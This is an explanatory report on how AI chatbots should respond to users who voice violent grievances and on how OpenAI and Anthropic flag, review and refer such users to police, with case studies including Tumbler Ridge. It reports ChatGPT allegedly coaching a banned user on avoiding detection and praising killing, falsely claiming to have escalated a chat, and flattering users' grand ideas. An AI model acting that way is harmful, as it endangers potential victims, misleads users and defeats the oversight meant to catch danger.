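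Crisis workers usually try to keep a person talking, because this gives anger time to fade and help time to arrive. A chatbot may need to do the same if a user is talking to no one else. If it ends the conversation just after a court has ruled against him, he may see one more institution refusing to listen. He can also move to an open model that is far more likely to agree with him, and no provider could notice if he began to plan an attack there.

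But keeping him talking isn't a success in itself. In the chat logs, conversations tended to last longer after the chatbot told users that their ideas had grand importance. After messages expressing romantic interest, they lasted more than twice as long on average. A provider that measured success by how long a troubled user stayed might reward the behaviour that keeps him fixated.

When the model ends the chat probably matters more than whether the provider lets it end chats at all. The model should first refuse to continue with the revenge and offer to talk about what the user can do tonight. If he keeps returning to the judge, it can warn him that it will end the chat, give him crisis contacts, and leave him a way to come back for help with something else. If he has just written that he is in his car with a gun, the model should not end the chat. It should tell him to move away from the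 gun and call emergency services, and keep answering while he does.

No published trial appears to have compared these approaches with real users. OpenAI could learn something from its own records, such as whether users return calmer, return angrier or don't return after it ends their chats. The last result would be the hardest to interpret, because those users might have recovered or moved to another chatbot.

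### Rants, fiction and intrusive thoughts

A woman who has spent all day arguing with her sister about their father's care might write that she wants to strangle her. Almost nobody who writes this means it. The model can ask what happened and help her work out what to say to her sister tomorrow. It is appropriate to ask directly about violence if she keeps returning to the idea, mentions a weapon, or says that she is driving over there now. Asking after every outburst would insult users and might teach them to type whatever answer stops the question.

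After reading a grievance conversation, a model might restrict fiction too much. A novelist may want a convincing character who kills a judge, and the model can write the character's resentment, his excuses and the scene after the killing. OpenAI aims to allow discussion of violence for historical, educational and similar reasons while leaving out detailed instructions, and a model can treat a novel the same way. It can make readers believe that the character got past security without describing a method that would work at a real courthouse.

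A model should give the label "fiction" less weight when the details match the user's life. If the man in the custody case asks for a story in which a father confronts a judge, and the story uses the real judge's name and building, the model should stop writing and ask him how he is. The model could be misjudging him, since people do write angry stories to vent. But he can vent just as well with a story about an invented judge, and the real judge would be safer.

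Users who describe intrusive thoughts need the gentlest reply, even though their messages can look the most alarming. A new mother may write that she keeps picturing herself stabbing her baby, that the images horrify her, and that she has hidden the kitchen knives. Unwanted thoughts like these are common among new parents, and they are also a symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder. People who have them are typically frightened by them and go to great lengths to avoid acting on them. If the model treats her as a danger or ends the chat, it confirms her fear that she is dangerous and may discourage her from telling a doctor.

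The model can tell her that many parents have such thoughts and that having one is different from wanting to act on it. It can suggest that she talk to a doctor or therapist who knows about intrusive thoughts. It shouldn't keep reassuring her, because repeated reassurance can keep the fear going in obsessive-compulsive disorder.

The reply should change if a new mother's thoughts of harming her baby no longer horrify her. If she writes that a voice is telling her to hurt the baby, or that the baby would be better off dead, she may have postpartum psychosis, which is a medical emergency. The model should tell her to call emergency services and get another adult to stay with her and the baby until help arrives. A user in Moore and colleagues' chat logs also reported being told to kill, writing that "she" had told them to kill people and that they would try.

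## How do AI companies flag, review and report users?

While ChatGPT answers the man in the custody case, OpenAI's software may be checking his messages. If it flags them, someone at the company may read his chats and decide whether to ban him, tell the police or do nothing.

### One conversation, from flag to decision

Some of the flagging software that OpenAI described in April 2026 would miss this man. A blocklist catches known words or items, but he never writes anything as plain as "kill". Hash-matching needs a file to compare, and he has uploaded none. A classifier that scored each message separately might pass his question about when the courthouse closes. A reasoning model that read two months of chats together would have a better chance of flagging him, because it could connect the judge, the rifle and the failed appeal. OpenAI did not explain which patterns of behaviour count or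 how strong a sign must be to trigger a flag.

That setting matters because people have to read what the software flags. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Suppose each of them sends 20 messages a week and the software flags one message in a million. Reviewers would get 18,000 flags a week. At ten minutes each, one reviewer could handle 240 in a 40-hour week, so OpenAI would need 75 reviewers. If the software flagged one message in 100,000, OpenAI would need 750. Only the number of users is real, but the example shows why a company can't simply make its flags more sensitive. OpenAI described its reviewers as "a small team" in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025).

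OpenAI tells reviewers to consider both whether a user has broken its rules and whether he may carry out an act of violence. The man may have broken no rule, since people are free to call a judge corrupt and ask about opening hours. A novelist who keeps demanding bomb instructions, on the other hand, might break several rules and endanger nobody. If reviewers looked only for violations, they could ban the novelist and close the man's case without assessing whether he might become violent.

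If they send the man's case for deeper investigation, the result will depend on structured criteria that OpenAI did not list. So outsiders can't check whether investigators would give any weight to the failed appeal or the brother's alarm.

It is also unclear how far the investigators look beyond ChatGPT. OpenAI mentions "additional context" without explaining whether it comes from outside the account. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) describes a threat team at one technology company whose staff, several of whom have worked in law enforcement, research where a user lives, what he has posted on other platforms and whether he seems to have the means to carry out a threat. For the man in the custody case, court records and public posts could change the assessment completely, but collecting them would also mean compiling a file on someone who had perhaps only been angry.

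If OpenAI decides to ban a user, it aims to close their account immediately, ban any others they have and stop them opening new ones. The user can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to contest a referral to police, and the user might first learn of one when officers come to their door.

OpenAI plans to end chats that fixate on violence, a milder step than a ban. In 2025, Anthropic began letting two Claude models end abusive chats, but not when a user might be at imminent risk of harming himself or others, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations*. Under that rule, Claude would keep talking to the man on the night his appeal failed. OpenAI has not said whether ChatGPT will make the same exception.

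### How OpenAI's referral standard changed

OpenAI has described its standard for going to the police at least three times since August 2025.

| Date | Standard | Change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI "may refer" a case if reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | |
| February 2026 | OpenAI refers cases of "imminent and credible risk", and the user need not have discussed the target, means and timing | Reviewers can act on less explicit evidence |
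| April 2026 | OpenAI notifies police when chats indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", with the same flexibility about evidence | "May refer" has become "notify", and the words "serious physical" have gone |

The February wording comes from a letter that Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. O'Leary (2026) explained that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning" when it banned the attacker's account in June 2025. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, quotes the standard at the time as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". A man with a loaded gun can be an imminent risk even if he has no plan or never types one into a chatbot. If reviewers were looking for a plan in the text, they were applying a stricter test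 than the one Geist quotes.

The more flexible standard makes a clear difference in the custody case. The man has named a target, but the only weapon he has mentioned is a rifle he no longer has, and he has given no date. A reviewer who needed all three would probably not refer him. Under the newer wording, a reviewer could refer him because the signs have built up and he has just lost his appeal.

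OpenAI wrote in April that even without those details there may be a "potential risk of imminent and credible violence". Read literally, this newer wording would cover far too many people, because almost any furious person poses some potential risk. The actual threshold therefore depends on the unpublished criteria and on how reviewers apply them.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to police if it discovered the account today. This is better evidence of where that threshold now lies than a change of adjectives, because it identifies a real case that OpenAI would now decide differently.

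She also wrote that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago". The shooting had happened earlier that month, so the company had apparently started to loosen the standard before it. Her letter does not mention rechecking accounts the company had banned under the old standard. A provider that lowers its threshold could recheck its most serious earlier cases, but it would have to keep banned users' chats long enough to do so.

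O'Leary also committed OpenAI to setting up direct contacts with Canadian police, pointing users to local helplines, and periodically reassessing the thresholds its software uses to detect violence. OpenAI would also get better at recognising banned users who return. The attacker had opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public.

Critics disagree about what OpenAI should change next. Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues for more transparency about companies' standards rather than more reports to police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* points out that OpenAI's April account did not mention Tumbler Ridge or any other specific act of violence linked to ChatGPT. An anonymised case would have helped readers understand what "credible" means. AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal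 report that OpenAI employees had also raised alarms about failures to report violence.

### What the figures leave out

Rijo notes that when OpenAI announced more than 200 referrals for the third quarter of 2026, it gave no baseline and did not say which countries and agencies received the referrals, how many involved a threat to a specific person, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many users or chats they came from.

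Without those details, readers can't tell much from the total about how cautious OpenAI is. If its investigators referred 200 of the 400 users they looked at closely, they refer people readily, but if they referred 200 of 40,000, they refer very few. Neither ratio would show whether they chose the right people. To judge that, OpenAI would need police to share what they found, which police may be unwilling or legally unable to do.

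OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories as support. One was about a Brazilian farmer whom police arrested after OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies. If that is correct, it is a serious gap. In the custody case, the man's remark that the judge "ought to lose something too" could mean something different if the chatbot had just suggested that she deserved to suffer than if he made it unprompted.

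OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026 and include anonymised examples and "relevant data". The company promises updates every six months. According to Rijo, OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, bans or the number of chats it ends.

Companies can count their reports when they choose to or have to. OpenAI sent 126,597 tips about child sexual exploitation to the US clearinghouse for such cases in the first half of 2026. Anthropic sent 15,079 in the same period and breaks its total down by how it detected the material. These reports are easier to classify than threats, since software can often match a file to a known image. But a provider could at least publish how many users it flagged for violence, how many of those a person reviewed, and how many it referred.

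Emergency requests are counted separately because the police contact OpenAI first. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. Over the same six months, it disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for chat content, which came with legal process such as a search warrant, and 146 of 224 requests for other data, such as names and payment details.

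The low rate for emergency requests could mean that OpenAI examines them strictly, which would be sensible, since a stalker might pose as a police officer to get someone's data. It could also mean that some requests named accounts that didn't exist, or that OpenAI turned down requests about real emergencies. The figures don't show which explanation is right. OpenAI's transparency page doesn't show how many of the 28 emergency requests from the first half of 2026 it met.

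### How Anthropic's policy compares

Anthropic also reviews chats and reports some users to police, but it describes its approach differently.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Stated threshold | Notifies police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | May share data if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property" |
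| Who reviews | Trained staff, with mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases | A Safeguards Team runs detection and enforcement, and a human review team reported the Florida user |
| Who may be told | Police; parents of teenagers with linked accounts; an adult's trusted contact, for self-harm only | Police, government authorities or "other third parties" |
| What it publishes | An approximate number of referrals for one quarter, government requests and child-safety reports | Bans, appeals, government requests and child-safety reports, but no count of police referrals on its transparency page |

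The two thresholds are not equivalent. Anthropic's comes from its privacy policy, which sets out what the company may do with users' data. It does not require harm to be imminent, and it covers damage to property, but it only permits Anthropic to share data and does not tell staff when they should. This does not show that Anthropic reports people more readily than OpenAI does. Anthropic has not published a threshold for referrals, a gap that Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* criticises, so the clearest evidence of how it acts comes from individual cases such as the Florida arrest. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) says that arrest followed a report by Anthropic's human reviewers.

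Anthropic changed its privacy policy in July 2026, somewhat broadening the grounds on which it can disclose user data. The older version let Anthropic disclose data if it decided this was "necessary to protect the health and safety of you or any other person", according to a comparison by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. The new version requires disclosure to be only "reasonably necessary", and it adds harm to property and illegal activity other than fraud. The change alarmed some users, and a forum post, *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), argued that the company's good faith now replaces a warrant. The comparison doesn't support that, because the older version already let Anthropic decide when disclosure was necessary.

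The post's better point is that Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met the good-faith test, and a user can't challenge that decision before the company sends his chats to the police. OpenAI's users are in the same position.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives far more detail on bans than on referrals. The company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number of appeals. The total includes bans of people who used Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic did not separate the bans by reason, so the figures don't show how many users it banned over violence or how often those bans were mistakes.

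Other technology companies have similar clauses in their privacy policies. ConductAtlas quotes one that lets Meta share information with police or others when it believes this is reasonably necessary to protect people or prevent a death. Google's policy for YouTube Kids also relies on the company's good-faith belief. Users can learn from such clauses that a company may disclose their data, but not whether anyone reads flagged chats or what would lead the company to call the police.

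### Self-harm, parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI treats users who may kill themselves differently from users who may kill someone else. In August 2025, it said it was not referring self-harm cases to police because of the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. Its April 2026 rule on referrals also mentions only harm to others. A good argument for this is that people might stop talking about suicide if they thought it could bring police to their home, and that an armed response can make a crisis worse. But some users have nobody else who knows they are in danger, and a crisis line does little to protect them if they never call it.

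OpenAI may notify a teenager's parent by email, text message or push notification if software and then trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The parent gets only the information needed to keep the teenager safe and can't read the chats. In August 2026, OpenAI planned to add alerts about eating disorders, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

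Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI already notifies parents when it deactivates an account over violence and was also working on a notice for paused accounts. Parents get these alerts only if the family has linked its accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* describes software that estimates users' ages and moves those who seem to be under 18 into a more protected version. This can limit what a teenager sees, but it doesn't identify a parent for OpenAI to alert.

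The rule against involving police may have an exception for teenagers. A reposted news article, *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, reported that OpenAI might notify police if it detected an imminent threat to a teenager's life and couldn't reach a parent.

In August 2025, OpenAI was considering something like the trusted contact feature for adults. It promised the feature in February and April 2026 and introduced it later that year. The feature covers only self-harm, so the company has a separate channel for danger to other people.

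When the man in the custody case writes that there is only one thing left to do, he may mean suicide, an attack on the judge, or both. Suppose his trusted contact is his brother, who took away his rifle and could be at his door in ten minutes. If reviewers conclude that he may kill himself, they can notify his brother but would not normally call the police. If they conclude that he may attack the judge, they can call the police, but the feature doesn't let them notify his brother.

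OpenAI could extend the feature to violence, and in this case that would probably help. But the extension would be dangerous if the contact was also the target. A user may name his wife as his contact and later come to hate her, and she could go to his house after getting a vague notice that he is in trouble. Reviewers would have to check the chats for any hostility towards the contact, and any warning they sent her would have to mention it. Users would also need to agree to the wider use, since they chose the contact for a different purpose.

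### Conversations that no provider can review

These measures depend on the provider having access to the conversation. Some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A business that offers such a model to the public can check chats as OpenAI does. When OpenAI released safety policies for developers who use its open models, it encouraged them to add their own monitoring. But someone who runs a model on their own laptop is both the developer and the user, so they have no reason to add monitoring.

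The forum post about Anthropic presents this as an advantage, because nobody can hand over a conversation they never received. That applies both to a journalist protecting a source and to a man planning to kill his wife. The post acknowledges that the best local models are weaker than the leading commercial ones, but someone who wants to talk about revenge every night hardly needs the strongest model.

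Stricter reporting by the large providers could push some users towards local models. The most careful planners would presumably move first, while people who are impulsive, distressed or unaware of the rules would stay. This limits what referrals can achieve, but they can still help because many attackers, like those in the FBI study, are careless about what they reveal.

Business accounts create a smaller gap. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says the July 2026 changes apply only to its consumer plans. Separate agreements govern its business plans and developer platform. Some business customers negotiate zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep conversations after the model has replied. Software could still check each message as it arrived. But if it flagged the last message from the man in the custody dispute, a reviewer would have no earlier chats to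 read, and the message alone would look like ordinary despair.

A business that uses an AI company's model may keep its own copy of users' conversations. A law firm or clinic might have good reasons not to let the AI company store its clients' conversations, and it may know far more about a client than the AI company does. If the AI company doesn't store them, the business would need its own staff to notice danger and decide what to do. A small firm that has added a chatbot to its website may not have anyone to do this.

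### Should the model itself report?

An ordinary chatbot can't call the police, but an AI agent with access to email or a phone line could. The main argument for letting it do so is speed. Suppose the man writes at two in the morning that he is parked outside the judge's house with a gun. A flag might wait in a queue while the model is already reading and answering his messages.

But the model has only his word for where he is. He could be testing it, writing a thriller or using somebody else's account to send armed police to that person's door. A human reviewer can be fooled too, but can check the account's history and ask a colleague. A model would also repeat its mistakes. If it misread a common joke as a threat, it could report everyone who made the joke, and police would soon learn to ignore its reports. People with intrusive thoughts would have even more reason to keep quiet about them.

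A safer option would be to let the model send a chat to human reviewers and mark it as urgent. OpenAI already has separate reasoning models that flag chats, so this would be a small change. Unlike separate software, the chat model can ask the man whether he is thinking of hurting the judge and flag his answer. But he could persuade it not to send the flag, just as users talk models into other things, so the separate checks should continue whatever the chat model decides. OpenAI's April account mentions no such feature, and there are no published results to show how well it would work.

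A model that can't report anyone may still claim that it has. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the ChatGPT conversations of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who spent three weeks in 2025 believing that he and the chatbot had made a momentous mathematical discovery. When Brooks realised that the discovery was false, he wanted OpenAI to know what ChatGPT had done. ChatGPT assured him that it had escalated the conversation to the company for review, although it had no ability to do so.

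Brooks was not threatening anyone, but the same false assurance could be fatal in other conversations. A woman might tell a chatbot that her former husband has texted her to say he is coming to kill her. If the chatbot answers that it has alerted the authorities, she may lock the door and wait for police who aren't coming. A false promise of secrecy is also harmful, because a user may confess something he would have told only a lawyer.

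If a user asks ChatGPT whether it will tell anyone, an accurate answer might be:

"I can't contact the police or OpenAI myself, and I can't see whether anyone is reading this chat. OpenAI's software does check chats for signs of violence. Its staff may read the ones it flags, and the company may tell the police if it thinks someone could get hurt. If anyone is in danger now, please call emergency services."

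The model should give this answer whenever someone asks or seems to be relying on a mistaken belief about privacy. It shouldn't repeat the answer after every angry remark, and it should never use it as a threat. Saying "I'll have to report you" would be false and could provoke a man who already feels every institution is against him.

Some dangerous users will stop typing once they read the answer, which could deprive reviewers of evidence they needed. But OpenAI already publishes the same facts, so a careful planner can find them. If an AI system doesn't share them, the people most likely to be caught unaware are those who never thought to look, and most of them are harmless.

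What a model tells users about who reviews their chats also has to match the product. A copy of an open model on someone's laptop may have learned from its training data that companies review dangerous chats. If the owner's sister borrows the laptop and writes that he has threatened her, the model should tell her that nobody will review her message.

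## What happened in cases that were reported, or were not?

In June 2025, OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a teenager in British Columbia who had been writing about gun violence, but did not tell the police. In February 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported a user, and police arrested both before any attack took place.

### Tumbler Ridge: the flag and the ban

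OpenAI's software flagged the account after the teenager described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Some saw signs of a possible real attack and urged senior managers to contact the police. Managers decided the case did not meet the company's threshold for doing so, and OpenAI banned the account.

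The public learned of this only after the attack. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation on February 21, eleven days after the killings. The company said it had to weigh the risk of violence against privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. A threat assessment leader told Mother Jones that organisations often talk themselves out of reporting by dwelling on what would happen if they were wrong.

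OpenAI and the people suing it disagree about who decided not to alert police and why. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports claims that the company's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert them. OpenAI denies this. *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (ABC News, 2026) reports that plaintiffs also allege that a unit of threat assessment and counterterrorism specialists wanted to report the account, and that OpenAI refused because the chats would have exposed it to enormous legal liability.

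How to prevent another such failure depends on which explanation is right. If reviewers applied too strict a threshold, OpenAI could fix the problem by changing its criteria, as it says it has. If executives overruled specialists to protect the company, better criteria would not help much, because executives could overrule those too.

It is also unclear how alarming the June messages were. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that one lawsuit gives the flag's category as "gun violence activity and planning", but a category chosen by software may cover both a detailed plan and a violent story. In September 2026, the journalist Mark Follman reported that OpenAI had closed the account over mass-killing scenarios set in a famous real shopping mall, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026). A real location is more worrying than an invented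 one, although novelists use real locations too.

In December, The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter, lawsuit alleges* (2026) described a message in which the teenager told ChatGPT that she planned to attack the West Edmonton Mall. The article does not date the message or identify the account. If reviewers read it in June 2025, they saw her state an intention to attack a real place, and their decision is much harder to defend. If she wrote it later, it is irrelevant to what they should have done in June.

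### The second account and the attack

The teenager continued using ChatGPT through a second account. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes reporting by Follman, who read large parts of her chat history. According to Follman, she told the chatbot what had happened to her first account, and it advised her on how to avoid being flagged again. He found that ChatGPT sometimes refused her requests and sometimes helped.

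In an amended complaint filed on December 8, 2026, one victim's husband alleges that ChatGPT gave the attacker advice about firearms, wrote stories in which she committed murders, and told her that killing would make her infamous. He also alleges that the chatbot had engaged with her violent fantasies for more than a year before the attack. If so, the chats began months before OpenAI's software flagged them.

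On February 10, 2026, she exchanged her last messages with ChatGPT, about the timing of school shootings. That day she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five children and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School. She wounded 27 other people and killed herself.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police two days later. O'Leary acknowledged that OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return had missed the second account. By late September, the company had not answered Follman's question about whether its software ever flagged that account.

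The second account may have been the better chance to intervene. In June, reviewers had to judge whether several days of violent scenarios indicated a real threat. By autumn, OpenAI had months of further messages from someone it had already banned, and if the reporting is right, she had told ChatGPT about the ban herself. A reviewer who saw both accounts would have known that losing the first one had not changed her interests.

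OpenAI disputes the plaintiffs' account of the chats. In a December 6 motion to dismiss the lawsuits, it argued that none of her messages mentioned the school or any of the plaintiffs. It also accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, and said that in one of the quoted conversations ChatGPT had refused to engage and urged her "to get help immediately".

Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can refuse at one time and help at another. The full logs would show how often it did each. The RCMP probably has them, because a spokesperson told The Canadian Press that every company it had asked for information about the attack had complied.

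In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town. "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement," he wrote in a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2026). *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Altman conceded that OpenAI should have made the referral, but his apology does not establish that a referral would have saved anyone.

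### What if OpenAI had reported the account?

The police would first have had to find the user. The plaintiffs allege that she had told ChatGPT she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge. Because the town is small and remote, that information and her account details would probably have been enough to find her.

Local officers might then have recognised her. Besides taking and returning the family's guns, police had visited the house in 2023 after she lit a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms, according to Mother Jones. She had also thought about suicide, dropped out of school and been hospitalised against her will. An officer who knew that history would have read the June chats very differently from an OpenAI reviewer who had only the chats.

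Even without evidence of a crime, officers could have visited the house, asked her mother what she had noticed, checked for guns and brought in mental health workers. They could also have asked OpenAI to watch for new accounts, which might have exposed the second one.

There are also good reasons to doubt that this would have worked. Police already knew a lot about her, and it had not been enough. According to the authorities, she did not use the guns that police had returned, so removing those guns again might have made no difference. The attack was also eight months away, so one visit in June would have achieved little unless someone kept checking on her through the autumn and winter. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that in many cases police received a report and did not respond properly.

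These doubts compound, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there was a 90% chance that the report would have reached officers who knew her, a 50% chance that they would then have done more than visit once, and a 30% chance that this would have prevented the attack. The report would then have had a 13.5% chance of preventing the attack (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the last two figures were 80% and 60%, the chance would have been about 43%.

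On the first set of numbers, a referral would probably have failed. It would still have been worth making if OpenAI had only this case to consider, because a 13.5% chance of saving eight people saves about one life on average. But OpenAI would have had to apply the same standard to everyone who wrote similar things, including people who would never have hurt anybody.

A woman in Washington state may have known much more about the attack than OpenAI did. US prosecutors have charged her with conspiracy. They allege that she chatted with the teenager for months, gave her advice, and agreed to livestream the shooting and not to call the police, even after learning that the teenager had killed her own mother and half-brother. If that is true, she knew about the attack while it was under way and could have raised the alarm without having to interpret a chat log.

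### Attacks with no known flag

Tumbler Ridge is unusual because the provider noticed the user months ahead. In other attacks, there is no public evidence that it noticed anything.

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. The Tallahassee television station WCTV obtained the suspect's ChatGPT conversations. He had written about suicide, asked what happens to school shooters in court, and asked when the student union would be busiest. He also asked about operating his gun, and allegedly shot his first victim less than three minutes after ChatGPT answered. OpenAI says it identified his account after learning of the attack and gave the information to police.

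No human reviewer could have got police to the campus in three minutes. A refusal from the model was the only safeguard that could have worked at that point, and it might only have delayed him. The earlier questions gave OpenAI a better opportunity to intervene, but only if its software had connected them, because people ask about court sentences and opening times for all sorts of reasons.

A boy in Finland who stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school in May 2025 had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare, according to court documents that CNN reported. He made hundreds of queries, including some about earlier mass killings. OpenAI has not commented publicly, so it is not known whether its software flagged him and reviewers decided not to act, or whether nobody at the company saw his queries.

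### Users whom providers reported

**Lee County, Florida.** On September 26, 2026, a woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day, she wrote that she had gotten a new gun. According to the arrest report described in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its reviewers read them, and the company told the police. Deputies detained her at home without incident. On September 30, prosecutors filed a felony charge of making a written threat of a mass shooting or terrorism.

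The sheriff said the defendant later explained that she used AI like a "diary". The court gave her a public defender and set her first hearing on the charge for November 2. News outlets do not appear to have reported a verdict or a plea.

Anthropic understandably reported the woman, since she had named a place and said she had a weapon. But it is hard to know whether the report prevented an attack, because people often write things in a diary that they would never do. A conviction wouldn't settle the question, because she is charged with making a threat, and prosecutors would not need to show that she was preparing to carry it out. Evidence that she really had bought a gun or driven past the building would reveal more about the danger she posed, but neither Constantin nor Wilkins mentions any.

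OpenAI reported a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil, whom the authorities accuse of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The chats lasted two months. Police held him for 54 days. He was released on August 13, 2026, with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. He denies guilt.

These details come from Rijo, who relies on a Kyrgyz news site that cites the BBC, so some may have changed in the retelling. If they are right, a threat assessor would have taken the case very seriously, because the father knew where his son slept and an eight-year-old can't easily keep away from a parent. The ban on contact suggests that the authorities still saw some danger when they released the father. But if his lawyer is right that investigators never saw ChatGPT's replies, they may have misread what he wrote, and he lost nearly two months of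 his freedom and then contact with his son.

OpenAI cited this case to support its claim that its referrals in the third quarter of 2026 were disrupting violent plots, but it must have reported the man before that quarter began. He was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, so he was detained around June 20. The case may still be a success, but it cannot be one of the 200 referrals that OpenAI counted.

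OpenAI's other example was a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, which the local television station WPBF reported. Cyberstalking means repeatedly harassing or frightening someone electronically. Rijo gives no other details about the case, including whether OpenAI's referral started the investigation or added to an existing one.

A stalking case can be easier for police to check than a threatened massacre, because the victim can often show them messages and describe earlier incidents. Police then don't have to guess from a chat whether the user is serious, and they can also warn the victim.

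If a user threatens an AI company's employees, the company both holds the chat and is the target. It can warn its employees at once, tighten security at its offices, and check whether the user has also sent emails or shown up in person. It knows far more about the target than OpenAI would know about a judge whom a user mentions.

A company also has a stronger motive to report a threat against its own staff than one against a stranger. That motive is legitimate, since any employer would call the police, but it could lead the company to report an angry customer on evidence it would otherwise consider too weak. Providers could address this concern by publishing how many of their referrals involve threats against their own staff and whether they apply the same threshold to those cases.

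### How the cases compare

| Case | Named target | Plan | Means | Time between chat and police action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge, not reported | A real mall, reportedly; never the school, according to OpenAI | Violent scenarios in June 2025; the two sides dispute what they amounted to | Wrote about guns; whether reviewers knew she could get one is unclear | No action on the chats before the attack, eight months after the flag | Eight people killed; the attacker killed herself |
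| Florida State University, not reported before the attack | No person; he asked about the student union | Asked when the building would be busiest | A gun | No action on the chats before the attack | Two people killed and six injured |
| Lee County, reported by Anthropic | A sheriff's office | An alleged statement of intent, with no published date for an attack | Said she had a new gun | Four days at most | Felony charge; no known verdict |
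| Espírito Santo, reported by OpenAI | His son, and police officers | Allegedly discussed over two months | Not published | Not published | 54 days in custody, then release with restrictions; he denies guilt |

In the two cases that led to arrests, the users allegedly said whom or what they would attack. The Florida woman would probably have met even the stricter standard that OpenAI used in 2025. So her arrest doesn't show that providers have become better at recognising someone like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, whose June messages may have looked like violent fiction.

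It is also unfair to compare the two companies on these cases because they made their decisions at different times. OpenAI decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge account before any such case had become notorious. Anthropic's reviewers read the Florida messages seven months after the shooting, when people in their job knew what could happen if they didn't report a user.

### Why these cases prove less than they seem to

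People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how easily anyone could have predicted it, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. Someone who reads the Tumbler Ridge chats today can't help being influenced by knowing that the user later killed people. When reviewers read them in June 2025, the user was a teenager who, as far as they knew, might have been writing horror stories.

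The details published since then make the bias worse. Much of the most disturbing material, including her last exchange on the day of the attack, appears to come from the second account, and no one could have read it in June. A fair judgement of the June decision would use only the messages reviewers had at the time, which have not been published in full.

The staff debate is the best evidence that the danger was visible in advance, because those employees wanted to call the police before they knew what would happen. The strength of their warning depends on how often they had urged the same for other users. If they had asked for five referrals that year and one of those users became a killer, managers ignored a very good warning, but it was a much weaker one if they had asked for 500. OpenAI could work out the number from its records but hasn't published it.

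The choice of cases is just as misleading. When a provider fails to report someone who later kills, police and journalists look through the attacker's accounts, and the public eventually hears about it. Unreported users who never hurt anyone don't make the news. There are almost certainly far more of them, so a list of famous failures makes not reporting look more dangerous than it usually is.

Referrals also reach the news selectively. An arrest produces a court record and often a press statement from the sheriff. If officers instead visit a man, find that he is embarrassed by what he typed, and leave, probably only he and they will know. OpenAI linked to two news stories in support of more than 200 referrals, and at least one of the two falls outside the period it was counting. The other referrals may include several that prevented murders, or a great many that only led officers to people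 embarrassed by what they had typed.

Even a complete list of referrals would not resolve the paradox that Meloy described. For example, the Brazilian boy is alive, but nobody can know whether he would have survived without intervention.

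## Does a duty to warn reach AI companies?

No American or Canadian court appears to have decided whether an AI company must warn anyone about a dangerous user. The people suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge want a court to rule that it must. Their closest precedent is a California case about therapists.

### Tarasoff v. Regents

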